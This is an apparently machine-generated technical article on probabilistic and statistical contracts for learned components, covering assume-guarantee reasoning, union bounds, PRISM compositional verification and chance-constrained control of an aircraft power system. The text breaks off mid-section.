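# Probabilistic and statistical contracts for learned components

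## What a contract with a probability in it promises

In systems engineering, a contract is a pair of statements about a component: an assumption about its surroundings, and a guarantee about its behaviour that holds whenever the assumption does. A pump's data sheet is an informal contract that specifies the flow at a given voltage and temperature. Researchers proposed formal contracts for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, in the late 2000s. As commercial background, *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) reports that car and aircraft makers had stopped building everything in house and were buying whole subsystems from suppliers, so they found design errors only when the parts were put together. With contracts, each supplier can work alone and the buyer can check before assembly that the parts will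 fit.

Under a probabilistic contract, a component must meet its guarantee in at least a stated share of runs, rather than in every run. In a statistical contract, that share is estimated from data, and a second number expresses how reliable the estimating procedure is. Both kinds matter most for learned components, mainly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

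### Why a trained network cannot keep a contract on every input

A common design for an automated car works in stages. A perception module turns camera images into estimates, such as the distance to the car ahead. A planner uses those estimates to decide what the car should do, and a controller turns the decision into throttle, brake and steering commands. In the simplest versions, only the perception module is a neural network.

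Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, study a cruise-control system of roughly this shape, with planning and control in one module. Two networks do the perceiving: YOLO, which detects objects, and LaneNet, which finds lane markings. If x_t is the state of the car at step t and e stands for weather and light, one step of the loop is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(x_t, e))),

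where h is perception, g the controller and f the physics of the car. If h came with an error bound, the ordinary tools of control theory could prove the loop safe. YOLO and LaneNet come with no such bound, and their errors grow in rain and fog.

Bounds for learned components are hard to prove. A proof about every input needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and for a camera, no closed-form formula leads from the state of the road to the pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore replaces the camera with a generative model, so a proof covers that model rather than the camera itself. Network size is another obstacle. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that methods that compute approximate robustness bounds could handle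 about 10,000 hidden neurons, when networks in practical use had millions.

The guarantee is usually false, so more computing power would not make it provable. Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures of trained networks are easy to find, for instance by adding small malicious perturbations to an image, and that some images have no agreed label. Engineers can hope that conventional safety software contains no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues do not think that hope is reasonable for a network in a real application.

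The remaining option is to fit a contract to data and accept that it will sometimes fail. Miao and colleagues use a "perception contract", which maps each true state to a set of permitted outputs. The network's real outputs must always fall inside the set, and every output inside the set must keep the car safe. Program analysis can establish the second condition, but the first can only be checked on samples. They learned an inverse of such a contract from data, mapping each output back to the states that could have produced it, and used it to correct the perception module while the car was driving. In 45 simulated scenarios where the uncorrected car had ended up unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33. They attributed the other 12 to places where the learned map failed to cover the network's actual behavior.

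### Assumption, guarantee, composition, refinement

A trace is the record of one complete run of a system. A contract C = (A, G) consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, each of which is either true or false of a given trace. A trace satisfies the contract if A implies G, that is, if A is false or G is true. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool for checking systems with learned components, uses this definition. A trace in which the assumption fails therefore satisfies the contract whatever the component does. This is intentional, because a supplier whose contract assumes that a sensor stays dry is not responsible for how it performs under water. A component satisfies a contract outright if all its traces do.

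As an example, take a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at no more than 18 metres per second (65 km/h), with these three contracts:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visibility is at least 100 m | The estimated gap is within 2 m of the true gap |
| Planner | The estimated gap is within 2 m of the true gap | The planner orders full braking whenever the true gap is below 30 m |
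| Controller | The road is dry | Under an order for full braking, the car loses at least 6 m/s of speed per second until it stops |

The planner can meet its contract by braking fully whenever the estimate is below 32 m. From 18 m/s, the car then stops within 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 m, which leaves 3 m for delays.

Composition derives a contract for the connected modules from the contracts of each. Here the perception guarantee is word for word the planner's assumption, so the two modules together have a simple contract: if visibility is at least 100 m, the car orders full braking below 30 m. The general rule is less tidy. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a tool that computes such combinations, give the composite of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) the guarantee

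(A₁ ⇒ G₁) and (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

and the assumption

(A₁ and A₂) or (A₁ and not G₁) or (A₂ and not G₂).

Incer and colleagues call the last two terms failure terms because they describe runs in which a component's assumptions hold but its guarantee fails. Pacti uses these terms to rewrite the first term, then drops them. This process removes assumptions about internal signals, such as the estimated gap, from the whole system's contract.

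One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The contract of a perception module accurate to 1 m in visibility down to 50 m refines the one in the table, so the manufacturer can swap that module in without revisiting the planner's design. Refinement is also the last step of the safety argument. By the braking arithmetic above, the composite of all three contracts refines the one the manufacturer cares about, which guarantees that the car does not hit the stationary vehicle if the road is dry, visibility is 100 m, the car is travelling at no more than 18 m/s, and the vehicle is more than 30 m away at the start.

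No real network will satisfy the first row of the table on every trace. Delahaye and Caillaud instead let a component satisfy a contract "with level β", meaning that it meets the contract with probability at least β. The violation probability, the chance that a run breaks the contract, is then at most 1 − β. In their example, a buyer gives a supplier the probability distribution of certain inputs and asks for a component that meets the contract in 90% of runs. The distribution is part of the contract, so the same component can have a different level under a different contract. When one contract refines another, every trace that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one, so the weaker one holds with at least the same probability.

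### Violation probability, confidence level, degree of belief

In Vin and colleagues' motivating example, a regulator requires that a car never come closer than x metres to the one in front "in at least y% of cases with z confidence". Here y is the minimum percentage of runs that must be safe, and z is the required confidence that this minimum is met. For example, the regulator might require 99% confidence that at least 95% of runs are safe.

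The 95% is about runs of the car. It allows a violation probability of up to 5%. The 99% is about the test campaign. Vin and colleagues define it through a procedure V that takes in test results and puts out a lower bound on the true probability that the contract holds. The procedure is sound at confidence level c if

P(V's output ≤ the true probability) ≥ c,

so that somebody who repeated the whole campaign many times would get a correct bound at least a fraction c of the time. Ninety independent test runs without a single failure are enough for the sentence above, because a car that was safe in fewer than 95% of runs would get through all ninety less than 1% of the time. A longer campaign can raise the confidence, or tighten the bound, but the car stays as dangerous as it was.

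Bensalem and colleagues write the same nested form as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, with ε for the error and δ for the chance that the estimate is misleading. They rank it below a deterministic guarantee (no failures) and a purely probabilistic one (no failures with a certain probability). They still recommend it because the environment is too uncertain for a deterministic guarantee, and they know of no practical method that yields tight numbers for a purely probabilistic one.

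"99% confidence" means that a network safe in fewer than 95% of runs has at most a 1% chance of passing the test. The degree of belief we should have that a network which passed is safe in at least 95% of runs is a different quantity, and it can be much lower than 99%. Suppose that 999 of a thousand candidate networks are safe in 94% of runs and one is safe in 99.9%, and that all of them take the ninety-run test. Each of the 999 passes with probability 0.94⁹⁰, about 0.4%, which is well within the test's 1% error rate. On average, however, almost four of them will pass, against 0.9 for the good one. Someone who knew these proportions and saw a network pass should therefore be only about 19% sure that it meets the 95% mark. Calculating a degree of belief from test results requires a prior degree of belief, which here comes from the proportions among the candidates. A confidence level is calculated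 without one, so it can't determine how sure to be about a particular network.

Some contracts explicitly include beliefs about whether their guarantees hold. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how learned components perform in the field, divides operating conditions into situations and assigns to each a belief that the component's guarantee holds there. In principle, the belief about a perception module's guarantee can then serve as evidence for the assumptions of the modules that depend on it, but the paper evaluates only single components and leaves composition to future work.

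### "If A then G" is not "G given A"

A run satisfies a contract if the contract's assumption is false or its guarantee is true, so a contract can be satisfied with high probability just because its assumption is rarely true. Suppose a manufacturer writes a contract for fog: if there is fog, the estimated gap is within 2 m of the true gap. Fog occurs in 1% of runs, and the network's estimate is off by more than 2 m in all of them. The other 99% of runs satisfy the contract because they have no fog. The contract is therefore satisfied with probability 0.99, although the probability of an accurate estimate given fog is 0.

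The general relation takes two lines:

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A and not G)

P(G given A) = 1 − P(A and not G) / P(A)

Dividing by P(A) never makes the subtracted term smaller, so the first number is never below the second. They are equal when the assumption is certain to hold or the component never breaks the contract. Philosophers know this gap from a long dispute over the meaning of "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of Sue, who has a 10% chance of being offered a job. The probability that she declines given an offer is 10%, but "if they offer it, she will decline", read as a bare implication, is 91% probable, almost entirely because an offer is unlikely.

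The probability of the implication is therefore of little use unless we also know how often the assumption holds. If the implication holds with probability at least p and its assumption A holds in a share a of runs, then P(G given A) is at least 1 − (1 − p)/a. With p = 0.99, this bound is 0.98 when a = 0.5 and 0.9 when a = 0.1, but when a = 0.01 it is 0, which guarantees nothing. Vin and colleagues compute the probability of the implication, while Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, describe contracts that put a lower bound p on the probability of the guarantee given the assumption.

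For somebody who has to drive in fog, the conditional probability is the relevant one, but conditional probabilities do not chain. Suppose 1% of runs take place at night. Perception is accurate in every daytime run and in 99% of night runs, while the planner brakes in time in every daytime run and never at night. Then the probability of an accurate estimate given night is 0.99, and the probability of timely braking given an accurate estimate is just over 0.99. Yet the probability of timely braking given night is 0, because the planner's rare failures all occur in the rare situation that matters. Implications avoid this problem because their violation probabilities are all shares of the same set of runs, so they can be added.

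### Adding up the chances of failure

Let F₁ and F₂ be the events that the first and the second module break their contracts in a run. Adding P(F₁) and P(F₂) counts the runs in which both fail twice over, so

P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(F₁ and F₂) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂).

We can extend this to a third module by treating "F₁ or F₂" as one event and repeating the step. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at most the sum of the separate chances, which is known as the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If two modules meet their contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Vin and colleagues prove this composition rule. If the braking car's perception, planning and control modules each meet their contracts with probability 0.99, all three do so with probability at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97.

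The derivation does not depend on how the failures are related. If no two modules ever fail in the same run, the whole holds with probability exactly 0.97. If all three always fail in the same runs, it holds with probability 0.99. These are the Fréchet bounds, the tightest limits available when only the separate probabilities are known. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, can describe the cases in between. Independent failures would give 0.99³, or 0.9703, so assuming independence raises the guarantee by only 0.0003 in this case, which hardly seems enough to justify the assumption.

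For a hundred components at 0.99 each, assuming independence gives about 0.37, while the union bound gives 0, which is true but uninformative (a vacuous bound). The same limit applies to deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits Ernest Adams with the result that the improbability of a valid conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. Two premises at 99% therefore guarantee a conclusion probability of at least 98%, but a hundred such premises may guarantee nothing.

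Delahaye and Caillaud multiply the contracts' levels, β₁ × β₂, but they define composition only for contracts with separate random inputs, and they treat those inputs as independent. These conditions are hard to meet for modules in the same car, because they share the weather.

The confidence levels need combining too. Suppose each 0.99 is a lower bound at 99% confidence. By the union bound again, all three bounds are correct together with at least 97% confidence. (Vin and colleagues multiply confidences, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent, and would get 97.03%.) We can then say with 97% confidence that at least 97% of the car's runs satisfy all three contracts. But each contract is still an implication, so a run satisfies it whenever its assumptions fail. If clear visibility, a dry road and the other assumptions of the no-collision contract hold together in only a tenth of runs,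 the car could hit the stationary vehicle in 30% of those, or 3% of all runs, and the statement would still be true.

### What to ask about each number

A probability of 0.99 in a contract can come from a proof, a series of tests, a supplier's specification or an engineer's guess. ScenicProver lets a user assume that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence. Its combination rules treat assumed figures exactly like figures from testing, so only the record of a figure's source shows which kind it is.

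The union bound holds whether or not component failures are independent, but multiplying the components' probabilities assumes that they are. For Bensalem and colleagues, dependence also determines which error figure the analysis needs for the perception network. The network's average error rate is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. If they are related, the analysis needs an error figure for the particular input the network is processing.

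A contract with a probability in it needs to state the period over which the probability holds. Hampus and Nyberg's example specification does this by requiring that the chance of the system becoming unsafe at any point in its first 10,000 hours be under 5%. Theρε claim "99% accurate" gives no period. If it means correct on 99% of images, and one approach to a stationary vehicle takes a hundred images, the union bound on the probability of an error during the approach is 1, which is vacuous.

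The probability in a contract also depends on the environment. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error rate as a sum over inputs, each weighted by its probability in the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in use. A detector that errs on 10% of foggy images and 0.1% of clear ones has an error rate of 0.2% where fog makes up 1% of images, and 2.1% where it makes up 20%. Vin and colleagues note that their bounds, which come from simulator tests, are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and road to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for component guarantees to keep their assumptions about input distribution, model fidelity and statistics when they are composed. The union bound also requires this, because the shares it adds must come from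 the same set of runs. If the perception figure comes from clear-weather images and the planner figure from rainy simulations, their sum is not a bound for either kind of weather.

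## Checking two random components separately: the PRISM assume-guarantee rules

An engineer who has a probabilistic model of every component can join the models into one and compute the system's failure probability from it. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes the general technique, in which the engineer writes a requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and an algorithm checks it against a model with random steps. This becomes difficult when the joined model is large, and five components with a hundred states each can give a joined model of ten billion states.

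*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) presented the first fully automatic way to check probabilistic components separately, given suitable assumptions. The method is built on PRISM, an existing probabilistic model checker. Its results are proofs about models, so they include a probability but no confidence level.

### Random outcomes and open choices

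A probabilistic automaton has states and labelled transitions between them. Each step starts with a choice among the transitions available in the current state, and this choice has no assigned probabilities. The chosen transition then determines the probability of each possible next state. Engineers can model lost messages and faulty switches as random outcomes. They can use the choice of transition to model things they cannot assign probabilities to, such as the order in which parallel processes run or what the environment does next.

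In the paper's running example, a sensor powers down a device when it detects a fault. It should send a warning and then a shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, but fails with probability 0.1 without one.

Two automata run in parallel by taking shared actions together (here, the warning and the shutdown signal) and all other actions separately. When both take a shared action, each draws its next state independently, so their probabilities multiply. Any link between the components' failures must therefore come from the actions they exchange or from the open choices. If fog can blind two sensors at once, the engineer needs to model the fog explicitly, for instance as a third automaton.

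A scheduler settles the open choices. Based on the run so far, it assigns a probability to each available transition and may also assign one to stopping. Once the scheduler is fixed, every event has a single probability. A claim such as "the device fails with probability at most 0.02" must hold under every scheduler, so the model checker looks for the one that makes failure most likely.

The joined sensor and device have no open choices. The system fails only if the sensor skips the warning and the device then shuts down incorrectly. This has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the system is safe with probability 0.98. The device alone has an open choice, because either signal could arrive first. Under the worst scheduler, the shutdown signal always arrives without a warning, and the device is safe with probability only 0.9. To prove 0.98 without joining the models, we need an assumption that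 rules out this scheduler.

### Properties with a point of no return

The assumptions and guarantees in the 2010 paper are safety properties. A run violates a safety property as soon as its actions form a "bad prefix", a sequence that violates the property no matter which actions follow. A deterministic automaton reads the actions one by one and enters an error state when they form a bad prefix.

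The guarantee G in the example is that the device never fails, and its automaton enters the error state on the action "fail". The assumption A is that a warning comes before the shutdown signal. Its automaton moves to a harmless state if it reads the warning first and to the error state if it reads the shutdown signal first. Deadlines also fit this format if the model includes time, because a run that misses a deadline has a bad prefix.

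To check a property, PRISM runs the component and the property's automaton side by side. The lowest probability of satisfying the property is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching the error state. For the sensor and A, that is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

### An assumption that itself has a probability

The central query has the form

⟨A⟩≥p_A M ⟨G⟩≥p_G

and means that if M sits in a system that satisfies A with probability at least p_A, the system satisfies G with probability at least p_G. Formally, for every scheduler σ of M,

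if P_σ(A) ≥ p_A, then P_σ(G) ≥ p_G.

If A or G mentions an action that M lacks, M first gains that action as one that leaves its state unchanged.

This is an implication between two probabilities, each taken over all runs, so it differs from both P(A ⇒ G) and P(G given A), which the previous section compared. In the joined example, those two quantities are both 1, because the device never fails after a warning. The query instead uses the probability of G itself, which is 0.98 because the device fails in some runs where the assumption is false. An assumption that rarely holds therefore cannot make the result look better than it is.

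The query also gives a tighter bound here than the union bound. Suppose the sensor's contract is to warn before shutdown, and the device's contract is not to fail if it gets a warning. The sensor breaks its contract in 20% of runs and the device never breaks its own, so the union bound on system failure is 20%. The query lowers this to 2% because it uses the device's automaton, which describes what happens without a warning, a case the device's contract doesn't cover.

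### The two-component rule

The basic rule draws a conclusion about M₁ and M₂ in parallel from one check on each:

1. Under every scheduler, M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p_A.
2. ⟨A⟩≥p_A M₂ ⟨G⟩≥p_G holds.
3. Therefore, under every scheduler, M₁ and M₂ in parallel satisfy G with probability at least p_G.

A may mention only actions of M₁, and G may mention only actions of M₂ or actions that appear in A. In the example, step 1 checks that the sensor sends the warning first with probability at least 0.8. Step 2 checks that the device is safe with probability at least 0.98 under every scheduler for which the warning comes first with probability at least 0.8.

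The soundness proof starts from an arbitrary scheduler σ for the joined system and derives a scheduler for each component, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues call a projection. Many joint histories contain the same history of M₁, so M₁'s projection averages σ's choices over them, weighting each joint history by its probability. By a lemma adapted from Roberto Segala's 1995 thesis, a property that mentions only M₁'s actions is as likely in M₁ under its projection as in the joined system under σ, and the same holds for M₂.

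By step 1, A has probability at least p_A in M₁ under the projection of σ. By the lemma, the same bound holds in the joined system, and therefore also in M₂. Step 2 then implies that G has probability at least p_G in M₂, so by the lemma it also does in the joined system. Since σ was arbitrary, this holds for every scheduler, which proves the rule.

In the example, projecting the joined system onto the device turns the sensor's random fault into a random choice by the scheduler, which sends the warning first with probability 0.8 and the shutdown signal first with probability 0.2. Schedulers must therefore be able to randomise. They must also be able to stop, because one component can halt while the other keeps running.

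### From the query to a linear program

Step 1 is ordinary model checking, but step 2 involves two probabilities at once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues search for a counterexample, a single scheduler of M₂ under which

P(A's automaton reaches its error state) ≤ 1 − p_A, and

P(G's automaton reaches its error state) > 1 − p_G.

The query holds exactly when no such scheduler exists. Checking whether one scheduler can meet several probability bounds together is called multi-objective model checking. In 2007, Etessami, Kwiatkowska, Vardi and Yannakakis reduced this problem to linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. Roughly, the program has a variable for each transition, equal to the expected number of times the scheduler takes it, and its constraints make the expected number of entries into each state equal the expected number of exits. The error probabilities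 are linear in these variables. Solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

For the device, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Let w be the probability that the scheduler sends the warning first, and z the probability that it sends the shutdown signal first. The highest possible failure probability is the solution of

maximise 0.1z, subject to z ≤ 1 − p_A, w + z ≤ 1 and w, z ≥ 0.

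The maximum is at z = 1 − p_A, so the best provable guarantee is

p_G = 1 − 0.1(1 − p_A) = 0.9 + 0.1p_A.

| Probability of a warning before shutdown (p_A) | Best provable probability of no failure (p_G) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.9 |

The journal version, *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013), also uses this line in the other direction, from a required p_G to the p_A it needs. A buyer who needs p_G = 0.97 can accept p_A = (0.97 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0.7, so they can use a sensor that skips up to 30% of its warnings, which may be cheaper.

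In this example, the bound equals the true probability of 0.98. In general it can be too low, and the 2010 paper gives a way to bound the error. The solution to the linear program gives the worst scheduler for M₂. Fixing M₂'s choices to follow that scheduler leaves a smaller automaton, which may be small enough to join with M₁. The joined model represents only some of the system's possible behaviour, so its probability of satisfying G is an upper bound on the system's worst-case probability.

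Two further rules cover common arrangements. The circular rule applies when M₁ satisfies A only with some help from M₂. The verifier first proves a property of M₂ alone, uses it to prove A for M₁, and then uses A to prove G for M₂. The asynchronous rule applies when the components share no actions. Under this rule, the chance that both break their guarantees is at most the product of their separate chances of doing so.

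### Hours against minutes

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried the method on two protocols. In Aspnes and Herlihy's consensus algorithm, processes in a network try to agree on a value using a shared random coin in each round, and they fail if they have not decided by a given round. The asynchronous rule combines the coins from different rounds, and the result becomes the assumption for the processes. In Zeroconf, a computer joining a network sends several probes before using an address, and it fails if the address is already taken. The circular rule applies here. A second property is that the computer has its address by a deadline.

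These are some of the results, on a PC with 2 GB of memory. The parameter K sets the length of the coin protocol.

| Model | States when joined | Time, joined | Time, separate | Failure probability, joined | Bound, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 processes, 5 rounds, K = 20 | 671,894 | 1,347 s | 8.8 s | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 2 | 150,487,585 | 78,955 s | 376 s | 0.052483 | 0.052483 |
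| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 20 | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 472 s | unknown | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 592 s | 108 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf, 4 probes, deadline 14 | 2,288,771 | 128 s | 431 s | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Checking the components separately cut the time for the consensus model with 150 million states from 22 hours to about six minutes, with no loss of precision. The largest linear program had 141,168 variables both for this model and for the one with two billion states, because a longer coin protocol changes only the probability in the assumption. Linear programming is the bottleneck, and it made the separate check slower than checking the components together for Zeroconf with a deadline.

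The Zeroconf bounds are much weaker. With eight probes, the bound is more than 9,000 times the true failure probability. If the requirement were at most one failure in a million, the system's true failure probability would be a thousand times below the limit, but the separate check could not prove that the system meets it. The rule is sound in both case studies, but how loose the bound is depends on how well the assumption captures what one component needs from the other.

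The 2013 version adds properties that are not safety properties, such as "the protocol eventually terminates", and expected totals, such as time or energy. For these, its rules cover only schedulers under which every component keeps acting forever. For example, suppose a machine has two jobs to do. A fast attempt takes 1 second and fails 10% of the time, while a slow one takes 3 seconds and always works. Doing both jobs fast, with retries, takes 2/0.9 = 20/9 seconds on average, and each job done slowly instead adds 3 − 10/9 = 17/9 seconds. If the controller never switches the machine off and orders at most half a slow job on average, the expected time is at most 20/9 + 17/18 = 19/6 seconds, or about 3.2. The assumption about slow jobs is a bound on an average, which an ordinary true-or-false contract cannot express.

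For the consensus algorithm, the bounds on expected totals were also looser than the bounds on probabilities. With three processes, four rounds and K = 2, Kwiatkowska and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 260.3 on the expected number of steps, while the true maximum was 212.

### Finding the assumption

Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote all their assumptions by hand, using their knowledge of the protocols. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) automates this step for the two-component rule. It adapts L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from the answers to queries about it and does not train a network. The algorithm generates an assumption and PRISM checks it. If the check fails, PRISM produces a set of runs whose total probability is too high. These runs either lead to a better assumption or show that the system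 violates G.

This search can fail even when the system is safe, because some true guarantees have no assumption that proves them under the rule. In that case, Feng and colleagues report a lower and an upper bound on the probability of G. Some other frameworks avoid the problem by using assumptions that are models of the same kind as the components. A suitable assumption then always exists because the component can serve as its own assumption, although this saves no work. The argument does not apply to the 2013 paper, where assumptions are bounds on probabilities and expected totals, and the paper does not establish which systems have a suitable assumption.

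### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 0.2 and 0.1 in the running example are exact, but real values usually come from measurements. To allow for this, *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the rules by replacing the numbers with polynomials in unknown parameters, such as the rate of interference on a radio channel. Its example has a sender, a channel and a receiver. If collisions have probability below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if the channel meets that bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. When each statement holds for every parameter value in a given range, so does the conclusion that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7. Computing the probability of reaching a state takes polynomial time when the numbers are known, but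 deciding whether any parameter values meet a required probability is at least NP-hard.

Another option is to give each probability an interval. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, show that the two-component rule can then be wrong. In one of their counterexamples, a component visits the same state twice. Each time, it goes one way with probability q, which is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the other way with probability 1 − q. A bad run takes the first way and then the second. If q is the same on both visits, the bad run has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. In the joined model, however, the other component has changed state between the visits, so they count as different states and q can differ between them. With q = 0.9 and then q = 0.1, the bad run has probability 0.81.

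The right figure depends on what the interval means. If it is a range for one fixed but unknown rate, q cannot change between visits, and the parametric rules apply. If the rate drifts with the conditions, 0.81 is possible, and the check on the component must let q depend on the run's history. Mertens and colleagues prove that the rule is sound under this reading, provided the set of allowed distributions contains every mixture of its members, as an interval does. They also show that a common shortcut, which joins two interval models by computing a separate interval for each joint outcome, makes the rule unsound again.

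All these rules are for components that run in parallel. A separate line of research connects models end to end, so that one starts where another exits. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends this research to the requirement that a system keeps returning to some desired state.

### A neural network does not come with an automaton

Each PRISM rule needs a finite probabilistic automaton for every component. For a protocol, most of this automaton follows from the specification, which fixes details such as the number of probes and the odds of the coin. The engineer has to measure only a few quantities, such as the rate of message loss. A vision network has no such specification. It is usually a deterministic function from images to outputs. The randomness is in the images, and nobody has a finite list of them with their probabilities.

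An engineer can replace the network with a small automaton and estimate its probabilities from test images, as researchers have done for a taxiing aircraft, but the PRISM proof then covers the automaton rather than the network. The automaton also draws a fresh random outcome each time it returns to a state, whereas successive camera frames look much alike, so a network that misreads one may well misread the next. Suppose a network misreads 5% of frames. An automaton with a single state and an error probability of 0.05 gives three errors in a row a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the network's errors come in long stretches, the true probability could be close to one in 20.

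## Contracts with chance constraints for an aircraft's electrical power system

PRISM works on models with finitely many states, but many quantities in a machine, such as a battery's charge, vary continuously. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), Li, Nuzzo and colleagues developed contracts for such machines and used them to design a controller for an aircraft's power supply. Nothing in the controller is learned, but its guarantees are chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. Li and colleagues also apply such constraints to uncertain perception, such as the detection of obstacles.

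In Li and colleagues' contracts, the assumption and the guarantee are themselves statements about probabilities, so a system either satisfies the contract or does not. Delahaye and Caillaud instead use guarantees that are true or false of each run, and require them to hold in at least a fraction β of runs.

### A logic whose basic formulas are probabilities

Signal temporal logic is a language for stating how continuous quantities must behave over time, for instance that a voltage stays below a limit for ten seconds. Stochastic Signal Temporal Logic (StSTL) keeps the operators for time but has a new basic formula, μ^[p], which means

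P(μ(z_k) ≤ 0) ≥ p.

Here z_k contains the system's state, control input and random disturbance at step k, and the function μ is at most 0 when the condition holds. For example, if B_k is a battery's charge as a fraction of full, then setting μ = 0.3 − B_k and p = 0.95 requires the battery to be at least 30% full with probability at least 0.95.

Engineers build longer formulas with "not", "or", "until" and "always between steps t₁ and t₂". The negation of the battery formula is true when the probability that its condition holds is below 0.95. PrSTL, an earlier logic, negates the condition but keeps the probability threshold, so a formula and its negation can both be true. This happens, for example, when the threshold is 0.4 and the condition holds with probability 0.5.

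The time operators in StSTL combine whole chance constraints. "Always from step 1 to step 20, the battery is at least 30% full with probability 0.95" is therefore twenty separate statements, one for each step, and none of them concerns a run as a whole. Older logics such as PCTL can assign a probability to the behaviour of an entire run. Li and colleagues gave up this ability so they could translate each basic formula directly into a constraint in an optimisation problem.

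### From a probability to a safety margin

Suppose that Y = μ(z_k) has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then (Y − m)/s has the standard normal distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is Φ, and

P(Y ≤ 0) = P((Y − m)/s ≤ −m/s) = Φ(−m/s).

This probability is at least p exactly when −m/s ≥ Φ⁻¹(p), which rearranges to

m + Φ⁻¹(p) · s ≤ 0.

The chance constraint is now a deterministic condition on the mean, with a safety margin of Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations, or 1.645 standard deviations for p = 0.95. If the battery's charge has a standard deviation of 0.02, its mean must be at least 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.333.

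To use this condition, a controller must calculate how m and s depend on its decisions. Li and colleagues assume a linear system, in which each state is a weighted sum of the previous state, the inputs and normally distributed noise. Sums of jointly normal variables are normal, so every later state is too. For example, suppose each step adds an independent random error with standard deviation 0.01 to a battery's charge. After k steps the standard deviation is 0.01√k, because the variances add. The planned charge must be at least 0.316 after one step and 0.374 after twenty.

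In that example the controller cannot influence the spread. In the aircraft it can, because every load it connects brings its own random demand. The standard deviation is then the length of a vector v whose entries depend linearly on the inputs, and a length (the square root of a sum of squares) makes the constraint nonlinear. To get a linear problem, Li and colleagues use the sum of the absolute values of the n entries, which is never less than the length and never more than √n times it. A constraint with the sum in place of s is strict, so satisfying it guarantees the required probability. A constraint with the sum divided by √n is lenient, so a plan that fails it certainly misses the required probability. (For p below 0.5 the margin is negative and the two swap places.)

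For v = (3, 4), the true length is 5, the strict value is 7, and the lenient value is 4.95. If v has a hundred equal entries, the strict value is ten times the true length, so a controller that relies on it may keep far more charge in reserve than the contract requires. Approximating the length with several linear pieces narrows the gap but takes longer to compute.

Li and colleagues also handle systems that jump between modes at random, for instance when a part fails. Their method for these systems doesn't assume a normal distribution. The solver goes through the possible sequences of modes, marks those in which the condition holds, and requires their probabilities to sum to at least p. The result is exact, but with two modes and twenty steps there are already more than a million sequences.

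### What the margin assumes about a perception error

This framework could include a vision network in a third class of systems, in which the machine behaves predictably but its measurements contain normally distributed errors. The engineer has to supply the mean and covariance of the network's errors, and the derivation above holds only if those errors are normal.

Suppose a detector's distance estimates are exact in 94% of images and 50 m too long in the other 6%. The mean error is 3 m and the standard deviation is 11.9 m. For a safety probability of 0.999, the Gaussian formula gives a margin of about 40 m, which is the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations. The error exceeds this margin in 6% of images, sixty times the permitted rate.

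Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that works for every distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. The probability that a variable exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). A probability of 0.95 therefore requires a margin of √19, or 4.36, standard deviations instead of 1.645, which may be acceptable. A probability of 0.999 requires 31.6 standard deviations, which is more than 370 m for this detector.

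### Contract checks as optimisation problems

A mixed-integer optimisation problem has some variables that can take any value in a range and others that must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. The 0–1 variables represent the logic of a formula. For a constraint f ≤ 0, the solver gets a variable b and the inequality

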